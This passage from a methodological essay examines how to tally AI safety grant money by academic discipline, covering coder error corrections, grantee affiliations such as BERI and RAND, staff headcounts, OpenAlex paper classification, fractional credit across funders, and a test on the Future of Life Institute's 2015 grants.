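Here that gives (0.0501 − 0.03) ÷ (0.70 − 0.03) = 0.03, or 3 percent. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction depends on accurate error rates, which have to come from grants that people have coded carefully. The same observed share would imply a true share of 4.4 percent if *f* were 2 percent, but only 1.5 percent if *f* were 4 percent. Checking 300 grants from other disciplines would estimate *f* with a standard error of about one percentage point, which still leaves a wide range of possible true shares. The rates must also come from records similar to those being classified, because a coder who does well on full abstracts will probably do worse on single-line descriptions.

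Sampling grants by the label they received is often easier. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* did this with 150 abstracts that its model had classed as biology and 150 that it had not, which people checked without seeing the model's answers. For philosophy, coders could check all 50 or so grants with the label, then a random sample of the rest. In the example, 41.9 percent of the first group and 0.95 percent of the second are really philosophy. Multiplying each rate by its group's share of all grants and adding the results gives 3 percent again. The second sample has to be large because only about one in every hundred grants in that group is a missed philosophy grant.

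When a field's share is measured in money, each error must be weighted by the size of the grant. Suppose the 1,000 grants total $100 million and each of the 30 philosophy grants is worth $50,000, so philosophy's true share is 1.5 percent. The coder correctly labels 21 of them and labels 29 other grants as philosophy by mistake. If those 29 are also worth $50,000 each, philosophy's observed share is 2.5 percent. If one of the 29 is instead a $10 million grant to a research institute, the observed share is about 12.5 percent, although the number of errors is the same.

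The formula still works if *s* becomes the fraction of philosophy money correctly labelled and *f* the fraction of other money wrongly labelled as philosophy. But a random sample of grants will often miss the few large ones that determine those fractions. Two people should therefore code every large grant by hand and sample only the rest.

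## What does the grantee's affiliation reveal?

When a grant's description is too short to classify, the recipient's name may identify a discipline. General support for a law school probably pays for legal research, even if the description never mentions law. But "affiliation" can mean three things, which often indicate different fields. The payee is the organisation that receives the money. The department is the part of a university where the lead researcher works. Training is the field of that person's degrees, especially a doctorate.

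### Payee, department and training

The payee is the easiest to find because almost every grant record names it. A coder needs the lead researcher's name and the university's staff pages to find the department. The researcher's training takes the longest to find because the coder usually has to search for a CV, a thesis or a LinkedIn profile.

| Evidence | Most useful for | Least useful for |
|---|---|---|
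| Payee | organisations that work in one field | universities, large institutes and intermediaries |
| Department | academics who lead a named project | interdisciplinary centres |
| Training | people who have no department | people who have changed fields |

A university's name alone is weak evidence of a grant's discipline. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025) describes a $775,000 gift to the University of California, Berkeley for computer scientist Anca Dragan's laboratory, which studies how AI agents can work with and around people. Berkeley also received $739,866 for a software engineering benchmark and $20,000 for work on AI standards at its Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Another $26,000 paid for a workshop on AI alignment and computational social choice, a field in which economists and computer scientists study how to combine many people's preferences into one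 decision. Because Berkeley is the payee for all four, a coder has to find out who led the work.

For academic grants, the department is usually the best of the three clues. Universities hire and promote people largely within disciplines, so a member of a law faculty probably uses legal methods even when writing about AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is an exception. His group also does interpretability research, so coding it by department would count machine learning experiments as physics. Interdisciplinary centres and schools, such as the one behind the Oxford project on cyber theft, are even harder to classify.

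A philosopher who now tests language models counts as a philosopher by training but a computer scientist by current work. Training is the more useful measure for someone with a philosophy degree who wonders whether people like them get grants. A funder who wants to know which research methods it is paying for will learn more from the department or the project description. It is safest to record training, department and project description in separate columns and choose between them later.

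### Payees that pass money on or divide it up

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that supports university research groups. Open Philanthropy initially valued it for the services it could provide to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and thought it might help other academic institutions similarly. Like the fiscal sponsors described earlier, it often appears in grant records as the payee for work that others do.

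Dragan's laboratory also received money this way. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — InterACT Lab* records a $59,400 grant to BERI to support the laboratory, separate from the $775,000 that went to the university. A tally by payee would put 93 percent of the combined $834,400 under a university and 7 percent under a charity, although all of it supported the same research group.

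BERI's other grants show why a coder can't simply label the charity "computer science" and move on:

- Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Risk Management Frameworks (2024)* (2024) describes $713,000 for developing risk management frameworks and analysing AI standards.
- Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) describes $56,915 for a workshop that brought together machine learning researchers and policy experts.
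- Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group* describes $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group, which is at MIT despite the "Berkeley" in the payee's name.

Together with the InterACT grant, these come to $859,315. The two laboratories account for 10 percent of that, and the work on risk management and standards for 83 percent. A codebook can handle such cases by classifying Y whenever a record describes a grant "to X to support Y". This rule works for BERI because its grant pages name the group or project, but it doesn't work when a record names only the intermediary.

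RAND presents a different difficulty, because it keeps the money but decides how to divide it. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) describes a $2.5 million gift to be spent at the discretion of Jason Matheny, RAND's president and chief executive. Matheny divided it among several initiatives, including a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. The page does not list the amount each initiative received.

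Under the codebook sketched earlier, the training programme would have no academic discipline. The China centre might count as political science. The graduate school and the research fund could each support several fields. Nothing in the record supports dividing the money equally among the four initiatives, and the list may be incomplete, so it is better to leave the whole gift under "insufficient information".

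Larger sums have gone to RAND on the same terms. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a discretionary gift of $10.5 million, and another of $6 million appears in the first section. Open Philanthropy also gave $14 million that Matheny assigned to biosecurity. These four gifts total $33 million, 42 percent of which has no obvious connection to AI. Anyone building an AI safety portfolio by searching for payees would wrongly include that money unless they also checked the funder's focus area.

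### Nonprofits and individuals

Looking up departments works well for academics, such as the lead investigators on the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. But much of the recent money goes to independent nonprofits, which have no academic departments. The Safe AI Forum, for example, received $1,167,513 from Open Philanthropy in two grants for AI policy. Lawyers, political scientists and former diplomats could all do that work, so the grantee's name doesn't show which discipline the money funded.

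Staff biographies can partly fill the gap. A coder can list the organisation's researchers, look up the field of each person's highest degree, and divide the grant in the same proportions. Suppose a nonprofit with ten researchers receives $1 million. Six trained in computer science, two in law, and two have biographies that mention no degree. The coder would assign $600,000 to computer science and $200,000 to law, and record the remaining $200,000 as unknown.

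This assumes that the grant pays for everyone equally, but it may pay for one project, or for computing power that only the engineers use. Staff pages also change, so the people listed today may have arrived after an older grant ran out. Archived copies from around the date of the award are a better guide. Biographies also vary in detail. A think tank may list every degree, while a small technical laboratory may give only names and photographs.

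Staff biographies also help coders identify the activity a grant funds. If half of an organisation's staff work in communications or government relations, much of a general support grant probably pays for advocacy, whatever degrees they hold. Coders should therefore establish staff members' roles before their fields of study.

Individual grantees are harder to trace. One Open Philanthropy grant supported projects by independent researchers whom Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, would mentor. The mentor's field is fair evidence of the projects' methods, since mentored researchers often work in their mentor's style, but it doesn't show what the researchers themselves trained in. A coder needs their names to find that out, and Open Philanthropy has omitted names from most pages about grants to individuals since 2023.

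### A headcount of whole organisations

A quicker approach is to give each organisation a single label and apply it to everyone who works there. Stephen McAleese did this for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation.

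The technical list has 604 full-time equivalents at organisations still active in 2025. Adding up its rows gives these totals:

| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of AI models | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 | 5% |
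| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Eleven smaller categories | 60 | 10% |

The miscellaneous category is the largest, and would have 200 of 629 if we included organisations that have closed. McAleese used it mostly for experimental research that covers several areas or fits no single one. It groups a company's researchers, at Google DeepMind, with the research training programme MATS and an academic centre, Stanford's Center for AI Safety.

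All of these categories are topics. Most of the people in the top four probably use the methods of computer science, but the list can't show how many trained in physics, mathematics or neuroscience. The "interdisciplinary" category has only ten people, which reflects how two organisations describe themselves rather than how many people in the field work across disciplines.

The non-technical list groups organisations partly by topic ("governance") and partly by activity ("research" and "advocacy"). The 45 organisations in the published table have 489 staff: 223 under "governance", 161 under "research", 79 under "advocacy" and 26 under forecasting and other small categories. The Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40 staff, is under "governance" although research is a large part of its work, so the 161 people under "research" are far from all the researchers.

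Giving each organisation one label also hides the variety of work within it. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, though the company does other kinds of safety research. McAleese reduced this problem by putting some organisations on both lists. The UK AI Security Institute has 50 people on the technical list and 25 on the other, and the Center for AI Safety has five on each.

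That last split shows how a headcount would change a tally of grant money. The example portfolio in the first section counted the Center for AI Safety's $1,866,559 as unknown. If we assign half to computer science and half to advocacy, computer science's share of the portfolio rises from 51.6 to 74.2 percent, and the unknown share falls from 45.2 percent to zero. The new figures look much more complete, but they depend on two guesses of five people each.

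One reader of the post noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, with 10 and 40 staff. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the current table has a single entry of 30. Other readers thought the staff counts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. McAleese agreed that they might be, because he had tried to count teams working full time on safety and would have missed people who work on it occasionally.

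The historical figures are less reliable than those for 2025 because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had its 2025 number of staff. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety staff in every year from 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people in total had worked on it, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese accepted that the model's figure was too high. If the early totals are too high, the estimated growth of 21 percent a year in technical staff is probably too low.

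The assumption doesn't affect the 2025 breakdown, but today's labels can be wrong for old grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is on the technical list as a theoretical research group until 2024, and on the non-technical list as an advocacy organisation from that year. A 2018 grant to it should therefore be coded differently from a 2025 grant.

The headcount also covers many people whom philanthropists don't pay. Four large AI companies and the UK government's institute employ 140 of the 604 technical staff. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the largest entry on the non-technical list, with 50 staff. The published table omits RAND, which has received millions of dollars from AI safety funders. McAleese's figures describe a workforce and would need substantial changes before they could represent a grant portfolio. Even a list of grantees sorted by organisation,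 such as the one for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has the same difficulty with mixed organisations.

### Researchers and advocates in AI governance

Classifying people by job title gives a finer count than classifying whole organisations. In *We're Not Advertising Enough*, Jason Green-Lowe, writing as Mass Driver (2025), used job titles to estimate that US AI governance had 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was then running out of money.

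Green-Lowe searched for staff on organisations' websites and, in some cases, LinkedIn. People with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as researchers, and those with titles such as "government relations associate" or "communications director" as advocates. Some managers counted as half of each. Green-Lowe divided support staff in proportion to the organisation's other work. The count excluded technical researchers, government employees, organisations devoted to field-building, and professors with no link to a policy institute or advocacy group.

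Depending on how two excluded groups are counted, the ratio could fall almost anywhere in Green-Lowe's own range of three to four. He omitted the ten people at his own organisation because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also omitted the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, because most of its research isn't about governance. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0.

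One objection is that many researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe replied by supposing that 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates. That would remove the equivalent of 20 researchers and add the equivalent of ten advocates, leaving about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to one. Both fractions are assumptions, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the result.

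The objection that nobody can check the list is harder to answer. Green-Lowe kept it semi-private because many policy organisations prefer not to attract attention, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it. He also decided who "works on AI governance" by what he called a snap judgement, and he had an interest in showing that advocacy was short of staff. The ratio is a plausible estimate by someone who knew the field well, but a second coder might get a noticeably different one.

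*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) applies Green-Lowe's figure to McAleese's 500 non-technical staff and concludes that only about a fifth of them do advocacy. But McAleese's total is worldwide and includes government offices, whereas Green-Lowe counted only the United States and excluded government employees. They also classify organisations differently. McAleese lists Apollo Research as a technical group that evaluates AI models, while Green-Lowe cites it as an employer of governance researchers in Britain.

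A separate dispute is whether the ratio is a problem. Both sides could accept the same count and still disagree about how funders should spend their money. Green-Lowe thinks advocates should outnumber researchers, since policy ideas are of little use until somebody persuades a legislature to adopt them. Sceptics worry that clumsy advocacy could offend politicians, tie AI safety to one party, or provoke opposition before supporters are ready. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe answers that a few hours of training can prevent most partisan mistakes, and that technology companies will oppose serious regulation whenever it appears.

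The count matters for a tally by discipline because it shows that "governance" covers two very different kinds of spending. If funding were proportional to staff numbers, about 22 percent of US governance funding would pay for advocacy and belong under "no academic discipline". The true share could be much higher or lower, because salaries and grant sizes differ. Even so, a coder who assigns every governance grant to law or political science will count the salaries of lobbyists and press officers as funding for those fields.

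## What can publications and their venues add?

A grantee's papers are often the most detailed public record of what a grant paid for. The grant's stated purpose may be only "general support", but each resulting paper has a title, a venue (the journal or conference that published it), and usually an abstract. To use this evidence, a coder has to link the grant to its papers, classify the papers by field, and divide the grant among those fields.

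### Linking a grant to papers

The clearest link between money and a particular piece of research is a funding acknowledgement, in which the authors state who paid for the work. An affiliation doesn't show this. However, authors often name the organisation that paid them but not the donor behind it. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), written with Serena Oduro, Silva credits a fellowship at the organisation Black in AI Safety & Ethics. Anyone tracing the money further would have to find out who funded the fellowship.

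OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works run by a nonprofit, makes many acknowledgements searchable. In its roadmap, OpenAlex (2026) reported extracting 27 million links to funders from the full text of papers. It now keeps a separate record for each grant. According to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), it has added grants from more than 30 funders, including the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation. A coder would still have to check whether it covers the donors in an AI safety portfolio, most of which are far smaller than these two agencies.

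Older warnings about OpenAlex's funding data may be out of date. In *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses*, Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues (2024) listed funder information among the details that earlier studies had found incomplete or wrong. In *Walden*, Haupka (2026) dates the improvement in funding data to January 2026.

If no paper mentions the grant, a coder can look at what the lead researcher published afterwards. This is weaker evidence, because a professor with several grants may publish dozens of papers unrelated to the grant being coded. Keeping only papers on the grant's stated subject helps, but many grant records give no subject.

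Errors in author records and publication dates add to the difficulty. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found the work of the Nobel-winning economist Claudia Goldin spread over three profiles. They also found a record that listed organisations from an article's funding note as the author's employers. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) reports incorrect publication years for 162 of 463 papers. Such an error could date a paper before the grant that paid for it.

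The same work may also appear twice, first as a preprint (a version released before peer review) and later as a conference paper. In *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall*, Li, Dinh and colleagues (2024) compared the words in the titles and author names of preprints and published papers. They dropped a preprint if at least 60 percent of the distinct words across the two records appeared in both. Without such a step, fields that routinely release preprints, especially computer science, would be overcounted.

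### Classifying by venue or by paper

The quickest way to classify a paper is by its venue. An article in a law review counts as law, and a paper at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, counts as computer science. Anyone can repeat the classification, and it works for records without abstracts, which Borrego and Urbano found make up 40 percent of OpenAlex's main collection.

Venue is a poor guide to a paper's discipline at conferences that accept many kinds of work. Silva classified 4,226 conference papers as AI ethics, meaning research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Of these, 65.8 percent had appeared at machine learning or language-processing conferences, so coding by venue would classify them all as computer science. That would be right for many of them, because a new algorithm for fairer lending decisions, for example, uses the methods of computer science.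 But the 4,226 also include 313 papers on normative and philosophical foundations and 183 on governance and law, and any of these that appeared at NeurIPS would be classified as computer science too.

Classifying each paper from its own text avoids this problem, but it takes more work and introduces more coding errors. Two people could apply the grant codebook to a few hundred abstracts, but for thousands of papers, most researchers rely on a database's classifier.

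### How OpenAlex assigns a field

OpenAlex sorts works into 4,516 narrow topics, such as "Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and Education". According to OpenAlex's *Topics*, OpenAlex created these topics by grouping works that cite one another, then had a language model name each group. Each topic belongs to one of 252 subfields, which belong to 26 fields and four broad domains. These upper levels come from Scopus, a commercial database.

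The OpenAlex classifier uses a paper's title, abstract and journal or repository name to estimate the probability that each topic is the paper's main one. The most probable topic becomes the main topic and determines the paper's subfield, field and domain. OpenAlex also records the second and third most probable topics.

A tally of AI safety work would need to use the subfields. Economics and psychology have their own fields in this scheme, but law and political science are subfields of Social Sciences, and philosophy is a subfield of Arts and Humanities.

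Published accuracy figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported that the top prediction of OpenAlex's classifier was right for 53 percent of papers on average, and for 72 percent when the record had all the information the classifier could use. The right topic was among the top three predictions 73 percent of the time.

OpenAlex replaced that classifier in October 2026. The old one was trained to predict which group of mutually citing works a paper belonged to, while the new one picks the topic that best fits the title and abstract. To compare them, OpenAlex had two AI models from different companies assign topics to a random sample of works without access to either classifier's output. It also checked both classifiers against the categories authors had chosen on arXiv, a large preprint server.

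| Test | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic matches the AI judges' choice | 24.8% | 81.7% |
| Field matches the AI judges' choice | 44.0% | 89.6% |
| Field matches the authors' arXiv category | 75% | 83% |

The first two rows are biased towards the new classifier, as OpenAlex acknowledges, because the judges used the same evidence that it was trained to use. The improvement on arXiv papers is much smaller, but it is probably a better guide for technical AI safety research, much of which appears there. It is a poor guide for law or philosophy, because arXiv carries few papers in either.

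On the judges' test, accuracy for subfields should fall between 82 and 90 percent, the figures for topics and fields. As with the coding of grants, errors at that rate could outnumber the works that belong to a small discipline. The classifier's confidence scores help to find the doubtful cases. It assigns at least 90 percent confidence to its choice for about 64 percent of works, and 94.5 percent of those choices are correct. If these figures come from the same test, only about 59 percent of its other choices are correct, so those works would be the ones to check by hand.

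About 10 percent of papers in OpenAlex usually have no topic, mostly because their records contain too little text. In February 2026, *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot* (Augustyn, 2026) reported topics missing from about 27 percent of the database, including more than 32 million articles. Another user estimated that over 80 percent were missing at the worst point, in November 2025. OpenAlex has since cleared a backlog of 17.9 million works, but a tally made that winter would have missed many of the newest papers. Users of these fields should therefore record the date of the data and the version of the classifier.

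OpenAlex also lets users run the classifier on their own text, including grant proposals. A coder could use it to classify both papers and the longer grant descriptions under one scheme.

### The animal cruelty article and AI regulation

In November 2025, Borrego and Urbano looked up how OpenAlex classified an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China. The classification didn't mention law at any level, from topic to domain. They explain that legal scholars write about the rules for every kind of activity, and that OpenAlex often identifies the activity but not the legal analysis.

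Research on AI regulation could easily be misclassified in the same way. A legal article about who is liable when an AI system causes damage might be placed in a topic about AI. Every paper in a topic gets the same subfield, whatever its methods, so the article would not be counted as law and would quite possibly be counted as computer science. Because the error moves papers in one direction, a larger sample would not cancel it out.

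Borrego and Urbano examined the old classifier's output, and the new one may handle the animal cruelty article better. But it still chooses a topic by subject, and OpenAlex didn't change the topics or their places in the hierarchy. If the closest topic for an article on AI liability belongs to a subfield other than law, even a perfect classifier will put the article in that other subfield. The accuracy figures above are averages over all works, so accuracy could still be poor for law.

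The second and third topics partly solve this problem, because a coder could read every paper that has an AI topic in first place and a legal one in second or third. But the coder should not treat the scores as fractions of a paper. A score of 0.3 for a legal topic means a 30 percent chance that it is the paper's main topic, not that 30 percent of the paper is legal analysis.

A subject classifier can also separate papers that share a method. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported machine learning researchers' views on governing AI, including which institutions they trusted. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported when such researchers expected machines to match people at almost all economically relevant tasks. Both papers used the same survey and had the same lead author, who worked in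 Cornell University's Department of Government at the time of the first. A classifier could reasonably put the first under politics and the second under artificial intelligence.

### Dividing a grant among fields

Suppose a $600,000 grant leads to three papers, and two of them thank other funders as well. A paper that thanks four funders is weaker evidence of what any one of them paid for than a paper that thanks only one. Fractional counting deals with this by dividing the credit for each paper equally among its funders:

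| Paper | Funders thanked | Field | Credit to this grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | computer science | 1 |
| Second | 2 | law | 0.5 |
| Third | 4 | half computer science, half philosophy | 0.25 |

The grant gets credit for 1.75 papers in total. Computer science accounts for 1.125 of that, law for 0.5 and philosophy for 0.125. In general, if paper *p* thanks *nₚ* funders and a fraction *gₚ,d* of it belongs to discipline *d*, the fraction of grant *i* to assign to that discipline is

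*fᵢ,d* = Σ (*gₚ,d* ÷ *nₚ*) ÷ Σ (1 ÷ *nₚ*)

where both sums run over the papers linked to the grant. The result is the same *fᵢ,d* that appears in the formula for a discipline's share of the money. If we gave the grant full credit for every paper instead, the division would look quite different:

| Discipline | Fractional credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | $385,714 (64.3%) | $300,000 (50.0%) |
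| Law | $171,429 (28.6%) | $200,000 (33.3%) |
| Philosophy | $42,857 (7.1%) | $100,000 (16.7%) |

Philosophy's amount more than doubles under full credit because its only paper has the most funders. Fractional credit also has the advantage of counting each paper only once when several funders' portfolios are added together.

Both versions rest on guesses, because funders rarely contribute equally and acknowledgements seldom give amounts. Counting papers also gives too much weight to fields that publish many short ones. If a grant pays for a machine learning group, which writes eight conference papers, and a lawyer, who writes one long article, law is credited with a ninth of the money even if the lawyer's salary took half of it. Where a project budget exists, it is a much better basis for dividing the grant.

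### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

Two recent studies classified thousands of conference papers on AI safety and ethics, regardless of who funded them. Their percentages measure research output and can't be read as shares of grant money. Companies, universities and governments pay for much of this work, and the resources behind a paper can range from a student's spare time to a large computing budget. The same limits apply to the preprint counts that some tallies set beside funding figures.

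In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) asked how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 216 safety and ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers whose main contribution was in neither area, leaving 6,442. Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one field, and mixed if they came from both. By this rule, 44.6 percent of the papers were pure safety, 45.9 percent pure ethics and 9.5 percent mixed.

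They labelled authors in the same way and linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In the resulting network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. But just over half of the 4,564 authors had mixed records, so the figure depends heavily on how the calculation treats them.

Some of the other evidence for a divide is weaker than it seems. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics camps, which Roytburg and Miller took as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few authors have very many co-authors.

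The two camps are also research communities, not disciplines. Many ethics papers are machine learning papers about fairness. The keyword list puts "AI governance" and "AI regulation" under ethics, so a search for law among only the safety papers could miss a legal paper that an AI safety donor funded.

The choice of conferences strongly affected the sample. Three specialist conferences on ethics, fairness and secure machine learning supplied 1.6 percent of the papers collected but 22.7 percent of those kept. Without the two on ethics and fairness, the final sample would have been about a fifth smaller, and most of the lost papers would have been on ethics.

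### How the choice of venues sets the mix

Silva had a different purpose, which was to test whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. The study covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025:

| Type of conference | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 52,977 | 76.5% |
| Language processing | 14,605 | 21.1% |
| Ethics and society | 1,708 | 2.5% |

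A language model read each title and abstract to pick out likely safety and ethics papers, then kept those for which safety or ethics was at least as important as any other aim. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety grew from 0.5 percent of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

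On samples, a second model agreed closely with the study's model in the first pass (kappa 0.89), but much less on which papers to keep in the second (kappa 0.46). The totals are therefore less certain than the first-pass agreement suggests. One author reviewed the models' disagreements and sided with the study's model in 29 of the 34 about which papers to keep.

Silva found that 97.1 percent of the safety papers had appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences, and 63 papers at the three ethics conferences. The technical conferences published 97.5 percent of all the papers in the study, so the safety papers were distributed almost as they would have been if scattered across the ten conferences at random. They made up 3.1 percent of the papers at technical conferences and 3.7 percent at ethics conferences. The ethics papers were more concentrated, with about a third of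 them appearing at the ethics conferences, which published 2.5 percent of all papers.

The list of conferences also limits which disciplines can appear. It has no law reviews, philosophy journals, or venues for economics or political science, so a tally by venue would count zero papers from each of those fields. Classifying the papers individually can only partly correct this. Silva placed 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, under technical governance and policy. Adding 200 law review articles on the subject would raise that share to 9.6 percent.

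The results also depend on how safety is defined. Silva counted interpretability and attacks on language models as safety but put general work on reliability in a separate class. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition. Silva's study included 1,882 papers that they had classed as safety. In a first pass, Silva classed only 27.3 percent of these as safety, 31.0 percent as reliability, 32.1 percent as general machine learning and 9.6 percent as ethics. Agreement on ethics papers was much higher, at 81.1 percent.

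Papers on interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended made up 72 percent of Silva's safety papers. These are topics, but the codebook also records each paper's methods, such as formal theory, human studies, and conceptual or legal analysis, which are much closer to discipline. About 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements and about 1 percent studied people, which fits a literature that mostly uses computer science methods. A coder could use the same list of methods for papers linked to grants.

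### Work that leaves no paper

Many AI safety grants produce something other than a conference paper, and some were never meant to produce research:

| What the grant produces | Why a count of papers misses it | What it undercounts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reports | organisations publish them on their own websites | law, political science, economics |
| Books | they take years and often lack good database records | philosophy, history, law |
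| Forum posts | they are outside the usual journals and conferences | philosophy, mathematics, some computer science |
| Technical reports and preprints | studies of conferences leave them out | computer science |
| Training, advocacy and journalism | they seldom lead to research papers | money with no academic discipline |

Existing reviews of the field leave out much of this work. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them from peer-reviewed sources. They warned that their selection excluded most preprints, as well as discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers post their ideas. Silva's study left out journals, workshops, preprints and industry reports.

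A broader database recovers some of the missing work. For 2013 to 2022, Alperin and colleagues found about 199,000 books and six reports in Scopus, compared with 1.3 million books and 204,000 reports in OpenAlex. But a report in OpenAlex is useful here only if someone can connect it to a grant, and missing affiliations make that harder. Borrego and Urbano cite research showing that more than 60 percent of OpenAlex records lack some or all information on authors' institutions, and that the problem is especially common in the social sciences and humanities, which already publish less at conferences.

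Theoretical work is easy to misjudge from conference papers. In Silva's data, agent foundations (the study of how an ideal reasoning agent would behave) accounted for six safety papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent because the rest of the field grew enormously, and Silva describes the topic as having almost disappeared. Neither count includes what theorists posted on forums.

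Dropping grants without papers can distort the result more than coding errors do. Suppose a $10 million portfolio contains $4 million for machine learning experiments, $1 million for a legal report, $1 million for a philosophy book and $4 million for training courses. If only the experiments have led to papers in a database, and the coder drops everything else, computer science appears to get 100 percent of the money when its true share is 40 percent. Grants without papers should stay in the total and, where possible, be coded from their descriptions or the grantees' affiliations.

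Recent grants have the same problem because their papers don't exist yet. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their survey in autumn 2019, but the paper with the forecasts is dated June 2022. The delay is probably shortest in machine learning, where the big conferences meet every year, and longest for books. A count made too soon after a grant will therefore tend to overrepresent computer science.

This delay affects most of the money. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026, as it expected to, 2025 and 2026 will account for almost nine-tenths of its commitments in those areas since the start of 2024. Papers published by the end of 2026 will mostly reflect grants from earlier years, when the organisation was spending far less.

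## Do the three methods agree on the same grants?

We can test all three methods on the 37 grants that the Future of Life Institute announced in 2015, because the public record gives a summary or abstract, a named investigator and an amount for each grant, and a list of papers that came out of the programme. The codes below are our own illustration. A single coder assigned them, without the double coding recommended earlier, so we cannot report a kappa, and other readers would code some grants differently.

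Elon Musk's $10 million donation paid for most of the programme. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It described these as the first grants that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. The awards listed in the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2015, *Making a Difference*, add up to $6,704,830, but the same report gives the total as $7.1 million, and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives $6.5 million. We use the listed awards, which are recommended amounts. The institute paid multi-year grants one year at a time, so a project that stopped early would have received less than the amount listed.

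### Topic codes

Sebastian Farquhar's public tally of AI safety budgets for 2014 to 2017 lists a topic for 34 of these grants. The table compares the shares from his 2016 column with those from the full awards.

| Topic | Grants | 2016 column | Full awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 21 | $1.25M (54.6%) | $3,406,883 (53.4%) |
| AI strategy | 8 | $0.78M (34.1%) | $2,270,248 (35.6%) |
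| AI ethics | 2 | $0.12M (5.2%) | $325,000 (5.1%) |
| Outreach | 2 | $0.10M (4.4%) | $268,050 (4.2%) |
| Rationality training | 1 | $0.04M (1.7%) | $111,757 (1.8%) |
| Total | 34 | $2.29M | $6,381,938 |

The shares differ slightly because Farquhar did not spread all the awards over time in the same way. His 2016 figure for the largest grant, to a research centre led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford, is a third of the award, while his figures for the other 33 grants add up to about 37 percent of their combined awards. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI, was for one year of work ending in September 2016, but Farquhar entered part of it under 2017. Counting full awards avoids such guesses about timing.

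The three grants missing from his tally matter more. They were $116,974 for a New School project on legal liability for autonomous systems, $136,918 for a University of Denver project on human control of weapons, and $69,000 for a summit on AI and work. None is technical, and the first two are among the most likely in the programme to count as law or political science. Adding all three lowers the technical share from 53.4 to 50.8 percent.

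Even the topic "strategy" has uncertain boundaries. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, Open Philanthropy counted six policy and strategy projects, while Farquhar listed eight under strategy alone. Open Philanthropy did not name the six projects, so nobody can check which grants account for the difference.

### Coding the summaries

Most of the summaries are at least a paragraph long and describe a method, so the codebook sketched earlier works much better on them than on one-line entries. The summaries appear on the institute's programme page without the investigators' names, so a second coder could repeat this step without being influenced by who led each project.

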